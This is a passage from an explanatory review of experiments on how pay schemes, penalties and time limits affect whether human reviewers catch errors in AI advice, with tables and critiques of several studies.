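None of these schemes paid less for a wrong answer than for no answer. In many jobs a wrong answer is worse, and a reviewer who isn't sure can pass the case on. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

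The experiments used questions chosen because a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 people and no money at stake, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the next experiment used answers stored from the first. Its 310 participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

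Three larger experiments added payments. They randomly assigned participants to have AI advice or not, and to be paid for accuracy or not. Paid participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2 (812 people), the payment rule appeared once, at the start, and participants rated their confidence after each question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the ratings and repeated the rule on every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

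| No money at stake → money at stake | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Right answers with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Loss from having the AI, in points | 18 → 16 | 17 → 11 | 20 → 13 |
| Questions declined without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Questions declined with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
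| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | shown automatically |

Here money did reduce the loss relative to the unaided baseline. The reduction was statistically significant in Studies 3 and 4 but not in Study 2, and it averaged about 5 points across the three (standard error 1.6). Marcoccia and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They had predicted that money would make people decline more questions and that having the AI would weaken this effect, but the weakening did not appear in any of the three experiments.

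People with AI advice still declined far fewer questions than people without it, even though they were losing money. Under the payment rule, participants could avoid any loss by declining every question, but those with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without it.

Confidence explains much of why people with AI advice answered instead of admitting they didn't know. When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, people can expect to gain by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. In Study 2, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed, but 17% of their answers were right. A penalty encourages people to admit ignorance only if they recognize it, and the AI advice had convinced them that they knew the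 answers.

### Better judgment or less use?

The advice in the film experiments was almost always wrong, so anything that led people to ignore it would have raised their accuracy. The improvement therefore can't show whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Testing that would have required questions on which the AI was right, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that they have not tested advice that is usually correct. The newer chatbots they tried got most of the film questions right.

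People asked for advice less often when money was at stake, but that explains only part of the gain in accuracy. In Studies 2 and 3, they skipped the AI on an extra 8% and 12% of questions. If they did as well on those questions as people without AI, this would have added two or three points to their accuracy, but it rose by about 7 and 5 points. In Study 4, nobody could avoid the advice and accuracy still rose by 7 points, so people must have rejected more of the answers they saw.

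Without a financial incentive, almost everyone in Study 4 seems to have copied the AI. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 6%, because one of the three stored answers to a question about a turtle happened to count as correct. Participants scored 7%, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying for correct answers closed about a third of this gap, presumably because some participants who remembered the film trusted their memory over the AI once a mistake would cost them ten cents.

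They could instead have looked the answers up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. But people without AI had the same reason to search, and money did not raise their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4. Searching is therefore probably not the main explanation, unless seeing a doubtful answer from the AI prompts people to search.

In the film task, both discernment, such as trusting one's memory when it is good, and general suspicion of the AI would have looked like an improvement. But if the AI were usually right, general suspicion would lower accuracy on questions this hard.

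The puzzle experiment is better evidence on this point. Its chatbot was right half the time, and people given pay and feedback accepted more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so general suspicion of the chatbot can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't show whether they judged the chatbot's answers better or only solved more puzzles themselves.

### Why the results differ

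The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted accepted errors and had no unaided group in the test, so their maze results show only that people followed wrong suggestions less often. Shaw and Nave also found that people did this less often, but the loss against the unaided baseline did not shrink. The fact-checking raters improved on neither measure. The loss against the baseline shrank only in the film experiments, where the advice was nearly always wrong.

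The experiments also differed in how they paid people and in how people could find an error.

| Task | Payment | Feedback during the test | How a person could find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | $0.01 or $0.50 per right answer | No | Trace the route on the screen |
| Puzzles | $0.20 and a lottery entry per right answer | After every answer | Work through the arithmetic |
| Film details | $0.10 won or lost per answer | No | Remember the film |
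| Fact-checking | Double pay for 80% accuracy | None described | Search the web and weigh the sources |

The size of the bonus does not explain the pattern. The largest bonus in the maze task and the bonus in the fact-checking task could each double a participant's base pay, but they had opposite results. In the film task, ten cents was enough to change behaviour.

Larger sums might not have helped the raters either. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi very high stakes on tasks that reliably produce errors, including an anchoring task and the Cognitive Reflection Test. No AI was involved. The students took longer when the stakes were very high, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The fact-checking raters also took longer without doing better. Enke's results make it less likely that twenty cents and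 a lottery ticket produced Shaw and Nave's 22-point rise in unaided accuracy, and more likely that feedback caused much of it.

The accuracy threshold is a plausible reason for the fact-checking result, because the other three tasks paid for each answer separately. With payment per answer, catching an error earns money even if the person has already made many mistakes. But the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because it was enough to make raters slow down, and unaided raters may have done better on the hardest sentences under the same rule. An experiment that paid raters for each correct sentence would show how much the threshold mattered, but Jain and colleagues did not run one.

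Feedback can change *q*, the person's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. The maze participants had seen the AI fail during practice, and Shaw and Nave's participants could find out after any puzzle whether it had been wrong. In the film task nobody learned that the advice was bad, which fits the high confidence of the people who followed it. But the maze result shows that people can respond to money without feedback during the test, at least if they have already seen the AI make a mistake.

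Whether people could detect the error best explains the results. Anyone who follows a line that crosses a wall can see that it is wrong, and a minute's arithmetic solves the widget puzzle. People may miss an error backed by real quotations even when they try hard to find it. The film task falls in between, because a few people could remember the right answer and the rest had nothing to check the advice against. This explanation came after the results, though, and no experiment has varied both the size of the bonus and the visibility of the error in a task where people review realistic AI output.

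Anyone planning a bonus for reviewers can first run a small trial to see whether they can find the AI's errors when they try. A few reviewers would get cases with known AI errors, plenty of time and a strong reason to find the errors. If they still miss most of them, a bonus will probably only slow their reviews, and the money would be better spent on giving them better evidence to check. If they find the errors in the trial but miss them in their daily work, the problem is more likely to be a lack of effort, and paying for each correct decision has a reasonable chance of helping.

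## Choosing which behaviour to pay for

Under accuracy pay, a reviewer earns the same for a correct answer copied from the AI as for one they worked out themselves. If the AI is usually right, they can earn most of the bonus without effort by copying all its answers.

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases and earns 10 cents for each correct final answer. The AI is right on 85 of them, and the reviewer alone would get 75 right. Working through a case takes effort that the reviewer values at 2 cents. A reviewer who checked every recommendation would catch 8 of the AI's 15 errors and reject no correct advice. The AI also flags the 20 cases where its confidence is lowest. These include 8 of its errors, and the reviewer would catch 5 of those 8 by checking them.

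| What the reviewer does | Correct answers | Bonus | Effort | Bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 85 | $8.50 | $0 | $8.50 |
| Ignores the AI and solves every case | 75 | $7.50 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| Checks every recommendation | 93 | $9.30 | $2.00 | $7.30 |
| Checks only the 20 doubtful cases | 90 | $9.00 | $0.40 | $8.60 |

The employer wants the reviewer to check everything, but the reviewer is $1.20 better off accepting everything. Checking everything would pay the reviewer more only if the bonus exceeded 25 cents per correct answer. At 25 cents, the employer pays $23.25 for 93 correct answers, $14.75 more than before, or about $1.84 for each extra error caught. Most of that money goes on answers that the AI supplied. Checking only the doubtful cases is already slightly better for the reviewer than accepting everything, so an employer might do better to change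 what the bonus rewards than to increase it.

### Paying extra for independent work

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turned this problem into a model and tested two alternative payment rules. In the model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. Solving costs effort, and both routes bring the same reward for a right answer and the same penalty for a wrong one. Someone who wants the best return accepts the advice whenever

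chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the person is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

With a reward of 6 pence, no penalty and effort worth 1.5 pence, the last term is 0.25, so a person who would be right 80% of the time working alone should accept any advice that is at least 55% likely to be right. Overreliance in this model is a cost-benefit choice, as it is in the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

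Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment that disappears only when effort is no burden to the reviewer. That seems too strong, because the reviewer's effort counts too, and some errors are not worth the effort of preventing. The misalignment matters when a mistake harms the organisation or a patient far more than it harms the reviewer.

The proposed solution is to pay a bonus to people who solve a case themselves and get it right. In the model, the ideal bonus is the effort divided by the person's chance of success, or about 1.9 pence in the example. A larger bonus leads people to solve cases that the AI would handle better. The right amount is hard to set because employers can rarely observe either quantity, and both vary between people and cases.

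In the experiment, 180 people from Prolific had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each image appeared with the AI's label, the AI's confidence and any bonus on offer, and participants chose whether to accept the label or classify the image themselves. The set included ten images that people usually classified better than the AI, ten that the AI usually classified better than people, and ten on which they did about equally well.

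Three groups of 60 each worked under a different payment rule, with the same maximum payout of £1.80. The baseline rule was ordinary accuracy pay. The static rule paid a bonus for any image that people classified correctly themselves. The dynamic rule paid a larger bonus, but only on the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
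| Pay for accepting a right label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for classifying an image correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI is unsure, otherwise 3p |
| Labels accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Labels accepted where people beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Labels accepted where the AI beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
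| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people pressed the accept button. As its designers intended, the dynamic rule also raised accuracy on the images where people beat the AI, by about 7 points compared with ordinary pay.

The evidence for that gain in accuracy is weaker than it looks. Holstein and colleagues report a gain of 0.25 standard deviations with a *t*-value of 9.7, but a difference of that size between two groups of 60 people gives a *t*-value of about 1.4, short of the usual threshold of about 2. They weighted each person's score by its precision, and the reported values are consistent with a calculation that counted those weights as extra participants. The drop in acceptance is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but the differences in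 accuracy are not, including the one-point gain over all images.

They also argue that the dynamic bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly only on images with a bonus. But the gains were 1.3 points with a bonus and 1.0 point without one, and that difference is too small to support the claim.

The choice also depends on speed. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 16.3 correct images per person under ordinary pay, 17.0 under the static rule and 15.4 under the dynamic rule. The dynamic group also reported a higher mental load. The researchers estimate that this load accounted for about a quarter of the group's slowdown, but that share is very uncertain. An employer with a fixed queue of cases might accept slower work for fewer errors. But if cases still waiting at the end of the shift go through unchecked, the dynamic rule could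 leave more errors in place.

### How people collected the static bonus

Under the static rule, participants earned 3 pence for accepting a correct label and 6 pence for choosing to classify the image and then entering the same label. The label disappeared from the classification screen, but anyone could remember it for a few seconds, so participants could double their pay by entering the label from memory instead of accepting it.

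Many participants seem to have noticed this. The share of answers that people entered themselves but that matched the AI's label was 45.4% under the static rule, 31.8% under the dynamic rule and 17.3% under ordinary pay. One participant wrote that when the AI agreed with them, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

Those rates overstate the gaming, because a person who recognises a blurred bicycle will enter the same label as an AI that also recognises it. People paid by the static rule classified many more images themselves, so they had more chances to match the AI honestly. If the rates are shares of all images, matching labels made up about 35% of the answers people entered themselves under ordinary pay, 52% under the static rule and 40% under the dynamic rule. Some of the remaining gap is probably gaming, and some may come from the static group classifying more images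 on which the AI was right.

The bonus was also too large for the time the work took. Holstein and colleagues set it so that accepting everything and solving everything would earn the same, assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds, or 15 images in five minutes. The static group accepted few labels and still completed about 27 images, at roughly 11 seconds each, so solving (or appearing to solve) paid better.

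Use of the accept button is a poor measure of reliance once pay depends on it. On the images where the AI beat people, the dynamic group accepted far fewer labels than the baseline group but gave more right answers. People in the dynamic group were still reaching the AI's answer, either by recognising the image themselves or by copying the label instead of clicking accept. Similarly, if an organisation pays reviewers to override the AI or to open the source documents, its records could show more of either with little change in how carefully the reviewers read.

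The dynamic rule reduced the opportunity for gaming by removing the bonus from half the images. But it depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors. If the AI is confident but wrong, people earn no bonus for catching the error. People accepted 45% of labels when no bonus was available, compared with 10% when one was.

### Taking money away for mistakes

An employer can also raise the stakes by deducting money for wrong answers. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, the reward and the penalty affect whether checking is worthwhile only through their sum. Gaining 25 cents for a right answer and losing 25 for a wrong one should therefore motivate as much checking as gaining 50 cents for a right answer, and it costs the employer less. People tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount, so a deduction might have a stronger effect than an equal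 reward.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith used deductions to create performance pressure. Crowdworkers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction and then answered again. The AI was wrong about half the time. One group received fixed pay. The other group had a possible $2 bonus for eight of the reviews and lost 80 cents of it for each mistake. For the remaining eight, the possible bonus was $1 and each mistake reduced it by 10 cents.

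Among 85 people who saw predictions without explanations, those facing the larger deductions switched to right advice more often than those on fixed pay (*p* = 0.008). Those facing the smaller deductions kept their own right answers less often when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.013). Both effects were tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means no overlap between the groups. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with deductions. In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction. Accuracy was 49% in both pay groups, and the larger deductions did not significantly increase switching to right advice.

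This is weak evidence that pressure improves the use of advice. Participants were no better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so taking more care was unlikely to help them much. Haduong and Smith also rejected about 75% of submissions for failed attention checks and similar problems. No group was offered the same amounts framed as gains, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of framing pay as a loss from the effect of paying for accuracy at all.

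Another flaw in the larger deduction was that three mistakes wiped out the $2. Someone who is right 48% of the time has only about a 12% chance of making fewer than three mistakes in eight reviews. Participants got no feedback, so they could not tell when the money had gone, but anyone who expected to make several mistakes had little money left to protect.

A trial at Clemson University varies the size of the penalty for wrong answers. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky describe a plan for 400 people to count objects in images, 30 at a time, with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A correct count earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the person's randomly assigned group.

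Someone who copies every recommendation can expect to earn 12.5 cents per image at the lowest penalty, 8.3 cents at the middle one and 4.2 cents at the highest, so copying is profitable on average at all three. The software records separately whether people reveal a recommendation and whether they use it to fill in their answer, so the researchers can see whether penalties make people consult the AI less or check its recommendations more carefully. Everyone also works without the AI, which provides a baseline.

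Chupak and colleagues predict that people will pay more for access to the AI when penalties are higher. Paying more is reasonable if people think the AI improves their accuracy, because each mistake it prevents saves them more money when penalties are higher. Penalties could therefore increase reliance on an AI that people trust. The trial was due to finish on 7 October 2026. Its registry entry was last updated on 15 September and contains no results.

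### When pay increases reliance

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Most participants received an algorithm's advice. They were given fixed pay, pay for their own performance, or a tournament for a prize. Both kinds of performance pay made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. Pay for individual performance raised the weight they gave its advice by about 9 percentage points in most of the tasks.

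The money led participants to rely more on the algorithm, which was sensible because it was much more accurate than they were and they had been underrelying on it. Even so, the error in their final estimates mostly did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Telling some participants that the algorithm also drew on the judgment of five experts increased reliance too, especially among those on fixed pay. A favourable description and a financial incentive may partly substitute for each other, since each gives people a reason to take the advice seriously.

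Older experiments had the opposite result. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier account of the study, cites experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which paid participants used a helpful algorithm less, apparently because they put unproductive effort into their own judgments. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to do whatever they believe is most accurate, so they may ignore good advice if they overrate themselves or accept bad advice if they overrate the AI.

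Medical students in Wuhan also followed the AI under every payment rule. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, asked 120 of them to choose a medicine for each of 20 patients described in exam questions. Each question had five options, one of them right, and students could choose one or two. They answered alone, read a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT 4.0, and answered again. Flat pay was 3 yuan per question. Progressive pay was 2 yuan for one medicine and 4 for two, whether or not they were right. Regressive pay was 6 yuan for the right medicine alone, 4.5 for the right one plus a wrong one, 1.5 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two wrong ones.

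| Before AI advice → after | Flat | Progressive | Regressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines chosen | 24% → 16% | 58% → 43% | 26% → 10% |
| Right medicine among those chosen | 56% → 77% | 67% → 83% | 66% → 78% |
| Only the right medicine chosen | 41% → 64% | 24% → 45% | 48% → 69% |

Progressive pay produced the highest accuracy when any answer that included the right medicine counted as correct. But these students achieved that by prescribing more, and they were the least likely to choose only the right medicine. Paying students for accuracy on this measure would have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

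Before the advice, students on regressive pay were about 10 points more accurate than those on flat pay, although the gap was no longer reliable after Wang and colleagues adjusted for differences between the students. After the advice, the gap disappeared. When a student's first answer did not include the AI's choice, the second one did about 91% of the time, and the share of students who changed their answers to follow the AI was almost the same under all three pay rules. Because most students adopted the AI's answers, their accuracy ended up near the 74% that the AI had scored in the researchers' tests. Wang and colleagues do not separate right advice from wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether paying for accuracy reduced overreliance. It does suggest that an accuracy bonus makes little difference when people accept nearly all the advice they get.

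### A prize for the top tenth

Employers sometimes reward only their best reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward in data annotation, where people check labels suggested by an AI. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas figure from each. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made four of the last seven wrong.

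Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The prize made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Participants offered the prize made slightly more corrections, including unnecessary ones.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small, that people may have thought it out of reach, or that they were already trying hard. The average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence. The task also limited what effort could achieve. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A larger prize might have helped with careless slips, but not with errors that people missed because they didn't know the difference between two types of emissions.

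In the same experiment, some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong to reject it, while others also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter the figure made fewer corrections, both needed and unneeded. Overall accuracy was slightly higher before the researchers adjusted for other factors (68% against 66%) and no different afterwards. If pay doesn't cover the extra work of correcting, accepting a suggestion is easier even for someone who suspects an error. An employer can pay for the time corrections take, or let reviewers flag a problem for someone else to fix.

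### Setting a payment rule

An employer who wants to pay for accuracy can deduct money when a reviewer is wrong or offer larger rewards when the reviewer is right. Deductions are cheaper, but no experiment here compares equal gains and losses, so research has not shown that losses motivate people more when they use AI advice. Penalties also work less well when people are confident in bad advice, as they were in the film-question experiments.

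The penalties for the two kinds of mistake can differ. Suppose a reviewer loses 30 cents for accepting wrong advice and 10 cents for rejecting right advice. The reviewer does best to reject any advice they think has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. These penalties suit a job in which a missed error does three times as much harm as a false alarm. If the harms are equal, they make reviewers too suspicious. Penalising only accepted errors is worse still, because rejecting everything then becomes the safest choice.

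Payment for each correct decision is usually a better starting point than a threshold or a prize, because every decision then affects every reviewer's pay. The evidence is consistent with this advice but does not prove it. Neither the fact-checking threshold nor the annotation prize raised accuracy, but both tasks contained errors that were hard to find, and the tournament for price estimates did change behaviour.

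Employers can verify a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. Paying $1 for each correct answer in a random tenth of cases gives a reviewer the same average return as paying 10 cents for every correct answer, as long as nobody knows in advance which cases will count. The sample needs to include accepted recommendations, because if auditors check only overrides, reviewers can avoid scrutiny by accepting everything.

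However, small audits are unreliable for judging individuals. In the opening example, a reviewer who copies the AI is right 85% of the time and a careful one 93%. On ten audited cases, the copier has a 20% chance of a perfect score and the careful reviewer has a 48% chance. Cases with known AI errors distinguish the two reviewers much faster, since the copier catches none of the errors and the careful reviewer catches about half. These cases need to be mixed with ones where the AI is known to be right, or reviewers will learn to reject whatever looks like a test.

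The right answer is often still unknown on payday. Holstein and colleagues suggest that accuracy bonuses suit medicine, legal review and content moderation comparatively well because organisations log individual decisions and can observe outcomes later. An employer in such a field can pay a base rate immediately and the bonus once the outcome is known. Long delays weaken the link between the decision and the bonus, so test cases with established answers may work better for regular payments.

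A bonus that rewards agreement between reviewers, in place of the right answer, can reward shared overreliance. Beck and colleagues point out that several annotators who see the same AI suggestion may agree because it influenced all of them. A second opinion is more informative if the second reviewer has not seen the AI's answer. If the organisation cannot establish the right answer even later, an "accuracy" bonus will actually pay for agreement, speed or overrides, so a flat rate is safer.

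## Giving people more time to decide

A bonus gives reviewers a reason to check the AI's advice, but they also need enough time to do it. Arguments for giving people more time often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Deadlines make people less accurate.
- Removing a deadline reduces overreliance.
- Making people take longer than they would choose to reduces overreliance further.

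A deadline could lower accuracy by the same amount with or without an AI, in which case removing it would not reduce overreliance. Allowing people more time is also different from requiring them to take it, since people who are free to think for a minute may still accept the advice in five seconds.

In the inequality *q* × *d* × *V* > *C*, a deadline mainly lowers *d*, the chance that checking exposes the error, because people may run out of time. A forced wait lowers *C*, the cost of checking. Normally people can move on sooner if they accept the advice at once, but if they have to wait anyway, checking takes effort but no extra time. The reviewer in the earlier example stood to gain 15 cents from checking, at a cost of 20. If 12 of those 20 cents were for time, a long enough wait would lower the cost to 8 cents and make checking worthwhile. However, the reviewer might still use the wait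 for something other than checking.

### What a deadline changes

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of a deadline in their second experiment, using the same puzzles and rigged chatbot as in their experiment on pay. They randomly assigned 485 people to either a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (228 people) or no limit (257 people).

| | 30-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 32.6% | 46.9% |
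| Right answers with the chatbot available | 38.9% | 51.9% |
| Puzzles on which people opened the chatbot | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| Right advice followed, once opened | 67.4% | 80.3% |
| Wrong advice followed, once opened | 72.3% | 74.6% |

The 30-second deadline lowered accuracy by 14 points without the chatbot and 13 points with it. But when people opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about three-quarters of the time, with or without the deadline.

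People without a time limit followed right advice more often, which might mean that they judged the advice better. However, the deadline's effect on following right advice did not differ significantly from its effect on following wrong advice (*p* = 0.102). Some people with a deadline may also have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer, and Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong.

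Their pooled analysis of all three experiments suggests that the deadline had little effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, but made those who did reject it less likely to find the right answer. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle about 18% of the time under ordinary conditions and 6% of the time with the deadline. The share who rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%, perhaps partly because of timeouts.

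The deadline also did not increase overreliance in the strict sense. In the pooled data, it lowered unaided accuracy by 13.5 points and accuracy with a wrong chatbot by 11.3 points, so wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 2 points less with the deadline than without it. An employer who removed such a deadline could expect more correct answers, but wrong advice would still lower accuracy by about as much.

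Pathology studies provide slightly more evidence that time pressure increases reliance. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Across 560 estimates, the average weight they gave the advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages combine good and bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found no significant effect of time pressure on how often automation bias occurred, although the resulting errors seemed to be worse under pressure.

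In that study, pressure also lowered performance less when people had AI help. AI can be especially useful when time is short. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) likewise found that having a chatbot from the start improved essays written with too little time.

### A model of anchoring and adjustment

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for reducing overreliance by giving people more time. It begins with a standard psychological account of anchoring, in which people adjust away from the anchor only until they reach an answer that seems plausible, because adjusting takes effort. Someone in a hurry stops sooner and ends up closer to the anchor, so more time should weaken the anchor's effect. Stopping early can still be a reasonable way to trade accuracy for time.

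Their model of a yes-or-no decision combines three kinds of evidence:

odds of "yes" = *E*ᵅ × *A*ᵝ × *P*ᵞ

- *E* is the evidence in the case itself, expressed as how many times likelier it would be if the right answer were "yes" than if it were "no".
- *A* is the same ratio for the AI's advice.
- *P* is the odds the person would have given before seeing either.

Someone who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the advice counts for more than it should.

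Suppose a reviewer has to predict whether a student will pass a course. Half of all students pass, and records like this student's are three times as common among students who pass as among those who fail. An AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a fail, which favours failing by a factor of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.33. If β is 1, the odds of passing are 3 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.3, and the reviewer rejects the advice. If β is 2, the odds are 3 ÷ 2.33², or about 0.55, and the reviewer accepts it.

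### Longer times and more disagreement

The first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* used this kind of prediction. Forty-seven people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. Then they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. These came in four blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order. Nobody could move on before the time was up.

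The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the main test they reversed eight correct predictions, two in each block, to create errors that people had the knowledge to catch. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time with 25. The estimated effect was one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so fifteen extra seconds could have raised the rejection rate by between 2 and 27 points.

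The experiment can't show whether people needed the extra seconds or benefited from being made to wait, because no group worked at its own pace. A trial run had suggested that 10 seconds was about the minimum for the task and 25 was plenty. After the experiment, only 15 of the 47 participants said that they had frequently used all the time available.

Extra time did not help with the other 28 predictions. The AI was right on 58.3% of all 36, so about seven of these 28 were its own errors. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28, however long they had. Even if all of those rejections were correct, participants accepted more than half of the AI's own errors. The reversed predictions were probably easier to catch because the student's record pointed towards the right answer, whereas a record that led the AI to a wrong prediction probably misled people too.

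### More time when the AI is unsure

Few organisations can give every case as much time as it might need. Rastogi and colleagues mention companies whose software flags more suspicious invoices than their experts can examine closely. They derived a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time, which gives the minimum to cases where the AI's confidence is high and the rest to cases where it is low. For example, a reviewer with 50 minutes for 100 invoices might spend 15 seconds on each of 80 high-confidence cases, leaving 90 seconds for each of the other 20.

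The rule is optimal if more time improves decisions when the AI is unsure but never when it is confident. To test this, the researchers recruited 479 people for 40 predictions, with the AI unsure about half of them. This time, participants could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
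|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a label saying how confident the AI was | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. On the cases in the last column, people who had 25 seconds and no label scored about one point higher than people who had 18 seconds, but still 24 points lower than people who had 25 seconds and no AI.

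The group with the label did do significantly better than the other groups with AI advice (*p* = 0.003). But telling people that the AI's confidence is low gives them a direct reason to doubt it, and no group got the label without the extra time. As Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the extra time.

The labelled group must also have made extra mistakes on cases where the AI was confident or right, which cancelled most of the improvement. The AI was about 60% accurate overall and 70% accurate when confident, so it was unsure and wrong on roughly 10 of the 40 cases. The labelled group got about 0.7 more of those cases right per person than the constant-time group, but only about 0.2 more right across all 40.

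With only 10 seconds and no label, people also agreed with fewer of the AI's confident predictions, 84% against 88% in the constant-time group. This was unexpected, because agreement should have risen if people lean on the AI when rushed. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending so long on the doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

### How far the criticisms reach

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Collins points out that the researchers did not preregister the experiments, so they had not publicly fixed their analysis in advance. They also released no data and reported a single test of the effect of time, which only just reached significance. These are serious problems for the first experiment because, with 47 people and two reversed predictions at each duration, another reasonable analysis might have found no effect. The second experiment is less vulnerable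 on this point, because researchers who try several analyses are more likely to find a false effect of time than to report that time alone made little difference.

Collins also argues that disagreement is a poor sign of adjustment. People may start from the AI's answer and move away from it, or they may form their own view and defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to. Both groups would disagree more often if they had time to find a reason. This weakens the evidence for the anchoring explanation, but it matters less to someone who only wants fewer errors, because the AI was always wrong on the reversed predictions and, with only two options, anyone who disagreed was right.

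More time did not make people disagree with the AI more often on the other cases, which suggests that they weren't simply becoming contrary. However, Collins finds the 10% disagreement rate on those cases too low to believe and suspects an error in the chart. If there is an error, this result can't be used to defend the experiment.

Another objection is that the researchers misled participants about the AI's accuracy. Someone who believes an AI is right 85% of the time should give its advice a lot of weight. In the example above, that belief raises the ratio for the advice from 2.33 to 5.67. Even with no bias (β = 1), the odds of passing then fall to 3 ÷ 5.67, or 0.53. The reviewer therefore accepts the wrong prediction, just as the anchored reviewer did.

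We therefore can't tell from agreement with the AI whether a reviewer is biased or misinformed. Both errors are equally harmful in practice, but they need different remedies. Reviewers who believe an inflated accuracy figure need the correct figure, and more time will help them only if it leads them to notice the AI's mistakes. Collins suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, the bigger problem would have been people following it too little.

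### Time before and after the advice

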